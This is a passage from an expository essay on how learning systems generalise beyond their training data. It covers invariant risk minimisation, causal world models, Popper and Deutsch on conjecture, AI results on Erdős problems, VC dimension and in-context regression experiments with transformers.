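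An example with two clues and two countries shows how this can happen. Suppose that in the first country, grass appears behind 80% of cows and 20% of camels, and a fence appears behind 90% of cows and 10% of camels. In the second country, the figures for grass and fences are swapped. Each clue is unstable. But if grass and fences occur independently of each other among cows and among camels, the number of these clues in a photograph predicts "cow" equally well in both countries, so a learner looking for a stable relation has no reason to reject it. A third country with other proportions would show that this relation is unstable too, but real photographs contain many more than two such clues.

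The problem is worse for non-linear models. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that a rule can nearly satisfy the IRM objective and match the best stable rule almost exactly on the training distribution, yet behave like a rule learned by plain training in environments sufficiently different from the training ones. If the environmental clues indicate the wrong answer there, its accuracy is close to zero. To prevent this, the training environments must roughly cover the possible ones, a requirement IRM was meant to avoid. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) adds that a practical form of IRM can fail even when two environments are enough to determine the stable rules.

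### A comparison with plain training

These are worst-case results, so IRM might still work well in practice. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) tested IRM and seven other specialised methods against plain training. Both researchers had helped to invent IRM. Their test suite, DomainBed, contains seven collections of images, each divided into environments such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. They hid one environment at a time, trained on the others and measured accuracy on the hidden one. This required training 45,900 networks.

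When each method's settings were chosen using held-back data from the training environments, plain training averaged 67.0% accuracy, IRM 66.0% and the best method 67.2%. No method improved on plain training by more than one point, however the settings were chosen.

One of the seven collections, Colored MNIST, suits IRM especially well, because the colour of a digit predicts its label to a different degree in each environment. IRM scored 51.8% on it and plain training 52.0%. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the settings using data from the hidden environment, IRM scored 70.2% and plain training 58.5%. So IRM could find a better rule, but the training environments did not show which settings would produce it. They argue that choosing settings is itself a learning problem and needs its own assumption about how the new environment relates to the old ones.

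Plain training did well partly because it used a large network and training images that had been randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured. Recolouring images at random trains the network to ignore colour. This also supplies a stable relation, but one chosen by a person rather than found by comparing environments.

Another possible reason is that penalties for instability interfere with learning the task. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) proposes that these penalties raise the training error and so hurt performance in both old and new environments. It describes a method that reduces such a penalty as far as possible without raising the training error, and reports results that support this explanation. If it is right, some of the poor results are due to the methods researchers have used to find stable relations, and are not evidence against looking for them.

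Teney and colleagues proposed training many different networks first and choosing among them afterwards. They made collages of four small images, each of which was enough to predict the label. In five runs of 32 standard networks, every network relied on the handwritten digit, the easiest of the four, and did no better than chance when only one of the other images was informative. A preference for simple rules can therefore keep a network from learning a usable relation. When they trained 32 networks together with a penalty for relying on the same features, each of the four images was used by at least one network in every run. Teney and colleagues stress that choosing which network to trust takes information that ordinary training examples do not contain, such as a few labelled examples from a new environment.

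### What a robust agent must have learned

IRM's failures don't show that a system must learn about causes to be robust, but Richens and Everitt (2024) prove this in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, given a demanding definition of robustness. A causal model here is a diagram of which variables directly affect which others, together with the probabilities of each effect, so it can predict what happens if someone intervenes, for instance by setting a variable to a certain value.

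Their theorem concerns an agent that makes a decision and receives a reward. The agent's regret is the difference between its expected reward and that of the best possible decision rule. If its regret is zero after every change of a certain kind to the environment, then anyone who knows the rewards needs only the agent's decisions to reconstruct the causal model of all the variables that influence its reward.

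A bet on a lamp shows how an agent's decisions can reveal a causal effect. The agent wins a point for correctly guessing whether the lamp is on. With probability q, which the agent knows, someone turns on the switch, and otherwise someone removes the bulb. If turning on the switch lights the lamp with probability p, the lamp is on with probability qp, so the agent should bet that the lamp is on when qp is more than a half. An observer who sees the bet change at q = 0.625 can therefore work out that p is 0.8 without touching the switch. The proof uses the same method for every variable, mixing interventions in different proportions and finding where the best decision changes.

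An agent with a little regret may change its bet slightly too early or too late, so the observer recovers only an approximate model. Richens and Everitt show that for small regrets the error in the model's probabilities grows in proportion to the regret, and that weak causal links may be missing from the model. They also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find low-regret decisions.

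The theorem has several conditions:

- The agent must cope with all "local" changes to the environment's variables, and with random mixtures of them. A local change alters a variable without regard to the others, for example by fixing it or shifting it by a set amount.
- The decision must not affect the pay-off by changing the environment. Diagnosing a patient qualifies, but steering a car does not.
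- The best decision must depend on how the environment behaves, since otherwise the agent could ignore it.
- The result covers almost all environments. The exceptions are finely balanced ones, such as those where a variable affects how much the pay-off varies but never its average.

The agent also knows which change has occurred. This strengthens the result, because coping with unknown changes is at least as hard.

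Richens and Everitt expect the result to hold without the second condition, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper whose title claims the result for decisions that do affect the environment. The first condition is the most restrictive in practice, since probably no existing system copes with every local change to everything that matters to its task. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to fewer changes would reveal less of the causal model.

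"Learned a causal model" also has a weak meaning here, namely that the agent's decisions contain the same information as the model. A table listing the right decision for every possible change would qualify, even if it looked nothing like a diagram of causes. So the theorem does not rule out a system that achieves robustness through coverage, although the table would have to cover interventions as well as inputs.

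It also does not show that varied training will produce a robust agent. Richens and Everitt say that training in many environments gives an agent an incentive to learn a causal model, but that the agent cannot learn one if its data fit several causal models. Even unlimited examples of two variables together are not in general enough to determine which causes the other. There is some evidence that networks can learn more than correlations when the data allow it. Richens and Everitt describe a network trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board inside the network, and when they altered this representation, the predicted moves changed to match, even for positions outside the training distribution.

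### Ten billion combinations

Sometimes the contribution of each part of an input stays the same, whatever the other parts are. Suppose a machine has ten dials with ten positions each, which gives 10¹⁰, or ten billion, combinations. If each dial position adds a fixed amount to the output, 91 exact measurements are enough to predict the output for every combination. An engineer measures one starting combination, then moves each dial in turn through its other nine positions while the rest stay at the start. This takes 1 + 10 × 9 measurements. The output for any other combination is the starting output plus the change measured for each dial that has moved.

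The saving depends on the effects being additive. If pairs of dials can also interact, each of the 45 pairs introduces 81 more unknowns, and the engineer needs 3,736 measurements. If all ten dials can interact in arbitrary ways, the engineer can't determine the output for any combination without measuring it.

It also depends on which combinations the engineer measures. If one position of one dial never appears, she could measure all nine billion remaining combinations and still not know what that position does. For this kind of structure, very few of the possible combinations are needed, but they must include every part and vary enough to separate each part's effect from the effects of the others.

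A network with no hidden layer and one input for each of the 100 dial positions can do nothing but add, so fitting the 91 measurements makes it right everywhere. Larger networks can represent interactions, and may learn some that do not exist. In the 2025 experiments by Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis with 100 facts and 10 templates, a learner that could only add a contribution from the fact to one from the template would need 109 well-chosen combinations out of 1,000. The transformer that failed after seeing each fact in two templates had about 200, so it needed more variety than the structure itself required. (It also had to work out which symbols were facts, which the adding learner would not.)

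Someone who does not know the structure has a reason to spread the training data evenly instead. Suppose a robot fails in 5% of trials, with 91% of the trials in kitchens and 1% in each of nine other kinds of room. It might fail every time in five of the ten kinds of room and never in the others, so it would fail half the time if tested equally in all ten. If the original trials had been spread evenly, a 5% failure rate would have meant 5% on the new test too.

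Loukas and colleagues prove a general version of this. They consider a known, fixed set of possible inputs and every test distribution that is spread widely enough over it. If a learner can reach the same error rate, below a half, whichever distribution it trains on, then training on uniform data gives the lowest worst-case error over those test distributions. The trainer does not need to know how widely the test inputs will be spread, but the strength of the guarantee depends on it. If they might occupy only a millionth of the set, the error rate on uniform data has to be below one in a million, because otherwise the learner could get every test input wrong.

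Loukas and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem ignores inductive bias. It covers every rule with the given error rate, however strange, so it does not account for a learner that uses the fact that the dials' effects add up and so needs only 91 measurements. The theorem also takes the domain as given, so it offers no guarantee for an eleventh kind of room.

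## The view that new knowledge is conjectured rather than drawn from data

A learner needs a set of candidates to choose from. The physicist's algorithm chooses among polynomials, a parity learner among eight rules, and invariant risk minimisation among the features that a network can compute. The philosopher Karl Popper and the physicist David Deutsch hold that such candidates never come from data. In their view, a theory starts as a guess, which observation can show to be wrong.

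### What observations can do

Popper's argument rests on a logical asymmetry. A thousand readings that fit y = x² do not prove it, because the next one may not fit, but a single reading of 5 at setting 2 refutes it if the instrument works. Science can therefore proceed without induction. People propose a theory, work out what it rules out, look for that, and replace the theory if they find it. A 2012 essay by Deutsch on the Oxford Martin School website quotes Popper's conclusion that "there is no such thing as instruction from without".

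Deutsch (2011), in *The Beginning of Infinity*, uses the night sky as an example. To the naked eye, it is a few thousand glowing dots and some faint streaks. Astronomers say the dots are balls of gas millions of kilometres across, which shine because hydrogen turns into helium inside them. Averaging or extending a record of dots does not produce the idea of an atomic nucleus, and more varied records, from other places and seasons, would still be records of dots. On Deutsch's account, somebody had to guess what the dots were, and observations then eliminated the worse guesses.

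He wants explanations, not just formulas that fit. Suppose the physicist's dial sets the current through a wire and her readings measure the heat it gives off. The formula y = x² fits the readings but doesn't explain why the heat follows a square. An explanation would be that the voltage needed to drive the current is proportional to the current, and the heat is the current times the voltage. This gives her a reason to expect 9 at setting 3, but also a reason for caution, since a very hot wire has a higher resistance and may melt. The explanation has implications for settings she hasn't tested because it describes the wire as well as the readings.

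According to Physics Today's review of *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch holds that a good explanation must not only be testable but also have details that are hard to change without losing the explanation. He contrasts explaining the seasons by the tilt of the Earth's axis with the Greek myth in which winter comes because a goddess misses her daughter. The myth is testable, since it implies that winter comes everywhere at once, but a storyteller could substitute another god with another grievance and explain winter equally well.

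Deutsch also rejects the idea that minds work by Bayesian updating, which means giving ideas probabilities and revising these as evidence arrives. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he imagines someone watching another person cut a groove in some wood and gather dry kindling. To imitate this intelligently, the observer has to guess what it is for. If she has considered only "carving a toy" and "mending a tool", updating can only shift probability between those two, however long she watches. It cannot produce "making a fire", because an idea she hasn't considered has no probability to revise.

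Deutsch's best-known example against induction is the calendar. He had seen thousands of dates that began with 19 and no exceptions, yet he was not surprised when dates began with 20. Several readers in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, reply that this refutes only a crude kind of induction. One points out that a learner given every year from 1900 to 1999 could notice what happens to a digit after 9 and predict 2000. The reply is fair, but the same reader adds that a return to 1900 would also fit the data. Richer data can help the learner choose between these predictions only if it can already represent both rules.

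### The specification argument

In *Creative blocks*, the full version of his 2012 essay, Deutsch based an argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI) on this view. He uses AGI to mean a program that can think as people do.

Someone who wants a program to convert Celsius to Fahrenheit can specify it by listing inputs and outputs, such as 0 giving 32 and 100 giving 212. The programmers may use any method that reproduces the list, and a tester can check the program's answers against it. Suppose a customer instead wants a new explanation of dark matter, the unseen material whose gravity seems to hold galaxies together. If she lists the acceptable explanations and the program prints one of them, it is not new, because she already knew it when she wrote the list. Without the list, the programmers have no description of a correct output. They would have to write an algorithm that can create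 explanations, and they have not been told what such an algorithm does.

Deutsch concluded that this ability "cannot be specified" in the way that other attributes of programs can. In 2019 he went further and wrote that developers of AGI would have to stop defining a testable objective and training a program to meet it, the method used to build nearly all the learning systems described so far.

The obvious reply is that a specification can give a test for answers instead of listing them. For example, a customer who asks for two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 can check any answer by multiplying, without already knowing that the numbers are 83 and 97. One reader in the LessWrong discussion proposes the same approach for dark matter, using a program that generates hypotheses at random, works out their implications and compares these with the data. He grants that this would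 be slow but thinks the remaining work is engineering. Another reader objects that calling creativity "just search" is as unhelpful as calling dark matter "just physics".

The check on a proposed explanation of dark matter is also much weaker than the check on proposed factors of 8,051. Multiplying the factors shows whether they are correct, but infinitely many hypotheses fit the existing data and differ elsewhere, which machine-learning researchers call underspecification. A better check would have to separate good explanations from bad ones that also fit the data, and Deutsch, following Popper, denies that there is any criterion of truth or probable truth that could do this. The reply is strongest in mathematics, where a computer can check a finished proof in full.

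### Open problems in mathematics

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester catalogues online. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a benchmark of 68 problems that Bloom picked for interest and difficulty from the 652 still open. Each is stated precisely in Lean, a programming language for proofs. Software accepts an answer only if it proves or disproves that exact statement and every step passes Lean's checks.

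Three of the 68 conjectures concern the smallest number of colours needed to colour every point of a plane so that no two points one unit apart have the same colour. In August 2026 there were three candidate numbers, so the benchmark has a conjecture for each. The people who wrote this specification did so without knowing the answer.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports the first official run. Five models each had one attempt at each of the 68 problems, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time per attempt. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, one with a counterexample and one with a proof. The other four models solved none. In extra attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups, Astra solved three more, at a total cost of over $220,000.

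These scores probably understate what the models can find, because translating a proof into Lean is a large project. An OpenAI model had earlier settled another Erdős problem, on unit distances, with an 18-page proof. The Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mostly because it had to derive a deep result that the paper could cite.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and acknowledged that some results without a Lean proof could contain errors. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. About 42% of the main results had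 a Lean version at that point. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a company representative said that about half of the results had appeared without full verification.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 Erdős problems as solved by October 29, many of them in the October release. The number of new theorems in the whole release is much less certain. When International Business Times published *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, mathematicians had not yet confirmed the most famous claims, which include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in theoretical computer science.

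Even the two solutions from the official run are enough to refute one version of the specification argument, because they show that people can specify a result they do not yet have if a complete check for it exists. Nobody knew a proof or disproof of either problem in August 2026, so nobody could have put one on a list of acceptable outputs. People still specified success exactly, and a program met the specification.

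The results fit Popper's account of discovery fairly well. A problem's statement does not contain the constructions its proof will need, and Lean's rejection of one attempt does not supply the next. The model has to propose something, find out that it fails and propose something else. This is the process Popper described as trial and the elimination of error, and the model could follow it even with a testable objective.

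But Lean checks only that a statement follows from the axioms, not that the result is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had found published solutions that Bloom did not know about. Lean would have accepted correct formal versions of those too. Lean also does not check that the formal statement means what Erdős meant, so Bloom reviewed the Lean versions that AI wrote for 18 of the 68 conjectures.

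It is also unclear how much such proofs explain. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports doubts about whether other people can follow the reasoning well enough to build on it. A million-line proof can establish that a theorem is true without helping anyone understand why, and Deutsch holds that this explanation is the knowledge that matters.

### Choosing the problem

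Deutsch would probably reply to these results that people chose the problems and the criterion of success. Bloom selected the 68 conjectures, and OpenAI selected the 4,000 problems. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* describes earlier work in which people likewise picked problems with checkable answers, models searched for solutions, and software checked them. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, OpenAI says that nearly every manuscript in the October release came from one prompt to one agent. Even if that is true, a person still set the problem. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland told *Scientific American* that people should treat the claim as unverified until others can use the model.

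Deutsch made the same point about chess programs in 2019. In his view, every improvement in them since 1948 has come from narrowing their search to moves that lead to a fixed goal. A human player can instead decide halfway through to aim for the most interesting position, or invent a different game. Deutsch accepts that the pursuit of understanding is a search through a space of ideas, but says it has no predetermined objective. "Objectives are ideas like any others", and the thinker creates and revises them during the search. On this view, proving a given conjecture is like finding checkmate because someone else set the goal, even if the proof is new and very hard to find.

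Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put a hypothetical case to Deutsch in which a future model, GPT-8, solved quantum gravity, the problem of reconciling quantum theory with Einstein's theory of gravity, and could explain why it had picked that problem and how it had solved it. Deutsch said this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. He thinks people recognise general intelligence in one another by their histories and cannot test for it as they test software. He describes human thinking as "primarily about choosing motivations".

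By agreeing, Deutsch named something that would change his mind, as a follower of Popper should. The theory of quantum gravity would be better evidence than the model's reasons for picking the problem, because physicists could criticise and test the theory in the usual ways. The reasons would be harder to assess because physicists have written at length about why quantum gravity matters, and a model trained on their work could give excellent reasons whether or not those reasons had affected its choice. It would be more persuasive if a model posed a question that nobody had asked and physicists came to think it worth asking.

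A doctoral student often gets her problem from a supervisor and her idea of a good answer from her field, so Deutsch can't require that a thinker's goals come only from the thinker without excluding people. He can require that she be able to criticise and replace both the problem and the idea of a good answer. Neither the Erdős run nor the October release gave a model a reason to do that.

### The conjectures a learner starts with

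Learning theorists reply instead that a learning algorithm does start from conjectures, namely its hypothesis class. A learner restricted to the eight parity rules starts with eight conjectures, and the labels of 001, 010 and 100 refute seven of them. *A Falsificationist Account of Artificial Neural Networks* argues that training neural networks also works by rejecting rules that fit badly. Learning theorists and Popper thus agree that data cannot produce a theory without candidate theories to test.

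They also have similar ways of measuring how much a set of candidates rules out. Popper counted how many observations it takes to refute a theory, and called a theory simpler if it took fewer. Any two exact readings at different settings fit some straight line, so it takes a third to refute the claim that the relationship is a straight line. It takes a fourth to refute the claim that it is a polynomial of degree two or less. The physicist's three readings would have fitted some such polynomial whatever they were, so the fit is no evidence for that claim. In Popper's example, four positions of a planet can refute a circular orbit, while refuting an elliptical one takes six.

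The mathematicians Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis developed a related measure for rules whose output is yes or no. A hypothesis class "shatters" a set of inputs if, for every possible way of labelling those inputs, some rule in the class fits. The VC dimension of the class is the size of the largest set it shatters.

The eight parity rules shatter the inputs 001, 010 and 100, because each of the eight possible labellings fits one of the rules. Any four inputs have 16 labellings, more than eight rules can produce, so the VC dimension is 3. The class of all 256 labellings shatters all eight inputs, so its VC dimension is 8 and no data can refute it.

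A low VC dimension brings a guarantee which, like the Occam bound, covers only new examples from the same source. With h for the VC dimension, and n and δ as before (the number of examples and the chance that the guarantee fails), every rule in the class satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

error ≤ training error + √((h(ln(2n/h) + 1) + ln(4/δ)) / n).

With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the added term is about 0.1 if h is 10 and 0.63 if h is 1,000. So a rule that fits its training data well will probably predict well if its class could not have fitted arbitrary labels. This resembles Popper's argument that a theory compatible with every possible observation gains no support from the observations people actually make.

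*Falsificationism and Statistical Learning Theory* (Corfield, Schölkopf and Vapnik, 2009) compares Popper's measure with the VC dimension and finds that they differ. Popper's measure depends on the fewest observations that could refute the class, whereas the VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can fit however they are labelled. The eight parity rules on three-bit inputs all label 000 as 0, so observing 000 with the label 1 would refute them all, although their VC dimension is 3.

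The gap can be infinite. Consider the rules that answer "yes" wherever sin(ωx) is positive, where ω is the only adjustable number. Four observations can refute the whole class, as Popper requires, because no value of ω gives yes, yes, no, yes at x = 1, 2, 3 and 4. But there are other sets of x values, of any size, for which every possible labelling has a value of ω that fits it. The VC dimension is therefore infinite, and the formula gives no guarantee.

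Corfield and his co-authors leave open whether Popper was a forerunner of this theory or was describing a different activity. Deutsch would say he was describing a different activity. The theorem is about choosing from a class that someone fixed before the data arrived. Data can refute all eight parity rules, as in the earlier example, but they do not supply a ninth. Deutsch considers thinking of the ninth rule the important step.

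Solomonoff's method seems to remove the need for that step, because its class already contains every hypothesis that a computer program can express. One reader in the LessWrong discussion says that this is what Deutsch is asking for, but the class is too large to search exhaustively. There are about 10³⁰¹ programs of 1,000 bits, and a computer that had tested a billion billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have tested fewer than 10³⁶. To find a good explanation in a reasonable time, a learner has to try promising candidates early, and the class does not provide a way to identify them.

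Popper does not explain how to choose which hypotheses to consider either. Conscious Entities' *Why no AGI?* (2015), a blog post on Deutsch's essay, objects that a follower of Popper must still decide which of countless hypotheses to adopt. It answers that people recognise good ones, and that recognition cannot follow rules because applying a rule requires first recognising the things it applies to. A commenter replies that this regress can stop at something hardwired in the brain. That seems right, and a trained network could serve the same purpose in a machine. Astra found its two official solutions in 15 or 16 hours each, so training had evidently made some attempts much more likely than others.

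The remaining disagreement is partly about who deserves the credit for that preference. OpenAI's engineers chose the architecture and the training objectives, and generations of mathematicians wrote the proofs that models like Astra learn from. Deutsch has a similar suspicion about artificial evolution, that much of the result comes from the programmers' knowledge. Another question is whether a system that originates proofs could also originate problems and standards. Deutsch thinks this takes a different kind of program, one whose makers have given up fixed objectives. Someone who regards problems and standards as further hypotheses may expect a learner to acquire them in the same way as the rest. They would still have to say what check the learner could use, since there is no equivalent of Lean for judging whether a question is interesting, and in the Erdős benchmark Bloom served as the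 check.

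## Experiments in which the edge of the training data is known

If the coverage view is right, a learner's performance should fall at the edge of its training data, whereas a learner with a general procedure should keep working beyond it. Some researchers test these predictions by training small transformers on artificial tasks whose full range they know.

These experiments usually use linear regression. A task is a list of coefficients, such as 2, −1 and 0, which turn three input numbers into the output 2x₁ − x₂. The transformer receives random inputs with their outputs, then predicts the output for one more input. The coefficients are not given in the prompt and change from one prompt to the next, so the transformer has to infer them from the examples by in-context learning.

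### From a list of tasks to a method

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, varied the number of training tasks. Each task had eight coefficients drawn from a bell curve, and the outputs were slightly noisy. They compared the transformer with two ideal predictors. The "list predictor" is given every training task and averages them, with more weight on those that fit the examples better, which gives the lowest possible error on the training tasks. Ridge regression, a standard fitting method that pulls the coefficients slightly towards zero, is the best possible predictor for new tasks from the same bell curve.

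Suppose there is one coefficient, the training tasks are "multiply by 2" and "multiply by 5", and a prompt contains ten examples in which an input of 1 gives an output of 3. At the noise level Raventós and colleagues used, the list predictor estimates the coefficient as 2.00 and ridge regression estimates it as 2.93. More examples of this kind bring the ridge regression estimate closer to 3, but only increase the probability that the list predictor assigns to 2.

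With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the list predictor and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. More examples of each task made the transformer more like the list predictor below a threshold of between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, and more like ridge regression above it. A transformer above the threshold could still have lowered its training error by matching the list predictor, so its success on new tasks depended on not fitting its training distribution perfectly.

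The threshold depends heavily on the setting. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) analyses a simplified model whose error on new tasks rose during training with 10 tasks but fell steadily with 100. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) used sequences in which each symbol's probability depends on earlier symbols, and estimated that a model would need about 7,000 tasks before it stopped reverting to memorised ones. Raventós and colleagues found that larger transformers had higher thresholds, as one would expect if models use a general method when they lack the capacity to memorise every task.

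However, *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (Yan, Yang and Zhong, 2026) found that memory was not the main cause in its experiments. In one experiment, a transformer predicted the next roll of a biased die from a sequence of earlier rolls. Three common dice supplied 90% of the training sequences, and a varying number of rare dice supplied the other 10%. When there were few rare dice, the transformer matched the rolls to a die from training, but when there were many, it learned to estimate the bias of any die from how often each face had come up.

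Adding rare dice also meant fewer sequences for each. When Yan and colleagues kept the number of sequences per rare die constant, the switch no longer occurred in the range they could test. Making the network 16 times wider only postponed it. They concluded that the switch came from a shortage of data per task. This is hard to reconcile with Raventós and colleagues' finding that, above their threshold, more data per task made the model more general. Yan and colleagues' range may have been too small to reach such a threshold.

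Yan and colleagues also found both methods inside one network. When they removed the part of its internal activity that represented the common dice, the network lost all the benefit of seeing examples from those dice, but only 12% of the benefit for new dice. When they removed a different part, it lost 96% of the benefit for new dice and 4% for the common ones. This is strong evidence that the network had a separate method for unfamiliar tasks and was not just blending the dice it knew.

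But a new task can lie inside the region that the training tasks came from. Raventós and colleagues drew their training and test tasks from the same bell curve, so they tested same-distribution generalisation, with tasks as the examples. A robot entering a new home in the city where it was trained faces the same kind of test.

### Training on part of a sphere

Goddard and colleagues restricted the training tasks to a cap on a sphere of tasks. In the main experiments, each task was a point on the sphere, given by ten coefficients whose squares add up to 1. The cap's size is its half-angle, measured from the pole to the rim, so a 90° cap covers half the sphere and a 180° cap covers all of it.

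They trained 12 transformers on caps from 15° to 180° in steps of 15°. Every training prompt used a freshly drawn task, so the number of tasks was practically unlimited. They then tested each transformer with prompts of 50 examples, using tasks from narrow bands at increasing distances from the pole.

Goddard and colleagues found that transformers trained on caps smaller than about 120° did well inside the cap and worse outside it. From about 120°, they did about equally well everywhere, even near the opposite pole, which is 60° from the nearest training task. This was one of three results the researchers had set out as possible. The others were that a transformer might fail outside its cap, or that it might improve gradually and do its best only after training on the whole sphere. Noise in the outputs raised the threshold to about 135°. Reducing the number of layers from ten to two or three,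 or the number of coefficients to three, left it at about 120°.

A learner that made ideal use of its training distribution could not have done this. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a task after seeing some examples is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability the task gives those examples. Tasks outside the cap have a prior of zero, so their probability stays zero however many examples the learner sees. The best it can do is choose the task in the cap closest to the true one.

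If the angle between the chosen task and the true one is a, this restriction causes a mean squared error of 2 − 2cos a. For a 120° cap and a task at the opposite pole, a is 60° and the error is 1, the same as for a program that always answers zero. The transformer's error was close to zero, so it had not become the ideal learner for its cap.

Goddard and colleagues' comparison with ordinary least squares, the standard method for fitting coefficients, suggests why. When a prompt contained only a few examples, transformers trained on caps of up to about 90° beat least squares on tasks from their cap. With so little other evidence, it helps to know that the answer lies in a small cap, so a model does better in training if it specialises. That knowledge is of little use when the cap is very large, and the transformers trained on the largest caps performed much like least squares.

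Ten noise-free examples are enough for least squares to find ten coefficients without error, but the transformers still made small errors. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) reports a larger difference in a related task, where a 12-layer transformer was much less reliable than a standard numerical method when the outputs came from a new distribution. A model that behaves like a textbook algorithm on one range of problems has therefore not necessarily learned that algorithm.

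### How much of the sphere was left

We can find the share of the sphere's surface inside a cap by slicing the surface into thin rings around the pole. In ten dimensions, the size of the ring at angle θ is proportional to sin⁸θ, so the share inside a cap of half-angle φ is the integral of sin⁸θ from 0 to φ, divided by the same integral from 0 to 180°. In three dimensions, sin θ replaces sin⁸θ.

| Half-angle of the cap | Share of the sphere in 3 dimensions | Share in 10 dimensions |
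|---|---|---|
| 45° | 15% | 0.75% |
| 90° | 50% | 50% |
| 120° | 75% | 94% |
| 135° | 85% | 99% |

These results support the sceptics' case. The transformers were trained on part of the sphere, but in ten dimensions they succeeded everywhere only when that part covered 94% of it, or 99% with noise.

But the share of the sphere covered in training cannot fully explain the switch. In three dimensions the switch also came at about 120°, when a quarter of the sphere was still missing. After the switch, the error did not grow with distance from the cap, as it would if the transformers relied on similar training tasks. This is good evidence that they learned a general procedure within this family of tasks.

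The 60° distance may overstate how far the procedure had to generalise. Reversing the sign of every coefficient moves a task to the opposite point of the sphere, so every task outside a 120° cap is a task inside it with the signs reversed. A learner with a built-in rule that reversing the sign of every output in a prompt reverses the sign of the answer could handle the whole sphere after training on half of it. The transformers had no such rule built in and needed more than half, so they may have learned something like it from the data.

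Goddard and colleagues also report partial success once the cap reaches 45°, where it covers less than 1% of the sphere. Near the opposite pole, transformers trained on caps of 45° or more had lower errors than the ideal learner for the cap. That learner does poorly there, since its error for a 45° cap is about 3.4, while always answering zero would give an error of 1. Beating it shows that the transformers could go beyond their cap, but not that they did well on the tasks outside it. More impressively, these transformers also handled tasks in the same directions with smaller coefficients, although all their training tasks had coefficients of the same overall size.

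### Many tasks and different tasks

In another experiment, Goddard and colleagues varied the number of tasks and their spread together. They used 12 cap sizes and ten numbers of tasks, from 4 to 2,048, and trained four transformers for each of the 120 combinations, which makes 480 in total. The results fell into three regimes:

- With too few tasks, the transformers learned the training tasks but failed on new ones, even inside the cap.
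- With many tasks from a small cap, they handled new tasks inside the cap but failed outside it.
- With many tasks from a large cap, they handled new tasks everywhere.

Both the number of training tasks and their spread mattered. Transformers trained on a few tasks scattered over the whole sphere could not handle new tasks even close to the pole, and those trained on 2,048 tasks from a small cap did not succeed outside it. The boundary of the successful regime ran diagonally across the chart of the results, so the number of tasks needed depended on their spread.

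Every task in these experiments was linear. Goddard and colleagues found similar switches, at angles from 60° to 135° depending on the setup, in smaller experiments with yes/no classification and with a simple non-linear function. But each experiment tested the transformer on the same kind of function it was trained on, so none tested whether a transformer trained only on straight lines could fit a curve.

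Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, tested this harder case by giving a small transformer examples of mathematical functions unlike those in its training. It behaved as if it were choosing a kind of function it had been trained on and adjusting it to fit the examples. If a model trained on straight lines through zero did this with the physicist's readings at 0, 0.5 and 1, it would fit a slope of 0.9 and predict 2.7 at setting 3, where the parabola gives 9. Training the model on more slopes would not change that prediction.

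### Combinations of training tasks

*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proves how far one simplified transformer generalises. The transformer has one layer of "linear attention", which omits the usual non-linear steps. The model multiplies each example's input by its output and averages the results. For random inputs, this average approaches the true coefficients as the prompt gets longer. The model then adjusts the average using weights it learned in training, and applies the result to the new input.

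Suppose there are three inputs, but every training task uses only x₁ or only x₂. Any apparent effect of x₃ in the average is then due to chance, so the best learned adjustment removes it. The model answers the task 3x₁ + 4x₂ correctly when given a long prompt, although no training task combined x₁ and x₂. For the task 3x₁ + 4x₃, it answers 3x₁, and its mean squared error stays at 16 however long the prompt is.

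Kwon and colleagues prove the general version. With long enough prompts, the model handles every task in the span of the training tasks, meaning any sum of multiples of them. If the test tasks tilt out of the span by an angle θ, the model loses a share sin²θ of what it should predict, which is 3% at 10°, 25% at 30° and 100% at 90°. Small GPT-2 models, which do have the usual non-linear steps, showed the same pattern in experiments.

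In this example, the training tasks form two lines in a plane, and the model succeeds on the whole plane. Two lines have no area, so measured by area, the training tasks cover none of the plane. A sceptic can reply that the covered region should include all combinations of the training tasks, and the model does fail outside that larger region. The two sides disagree only about where to draw the edge of the training data.

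The result also depends partly on the architecture. Whatever the training data, linear attention's output for a sum of two tasks is the sum of its outputs for each. The proof therefore gives another case in which variety helps because the hypothesis class suits the tasks.

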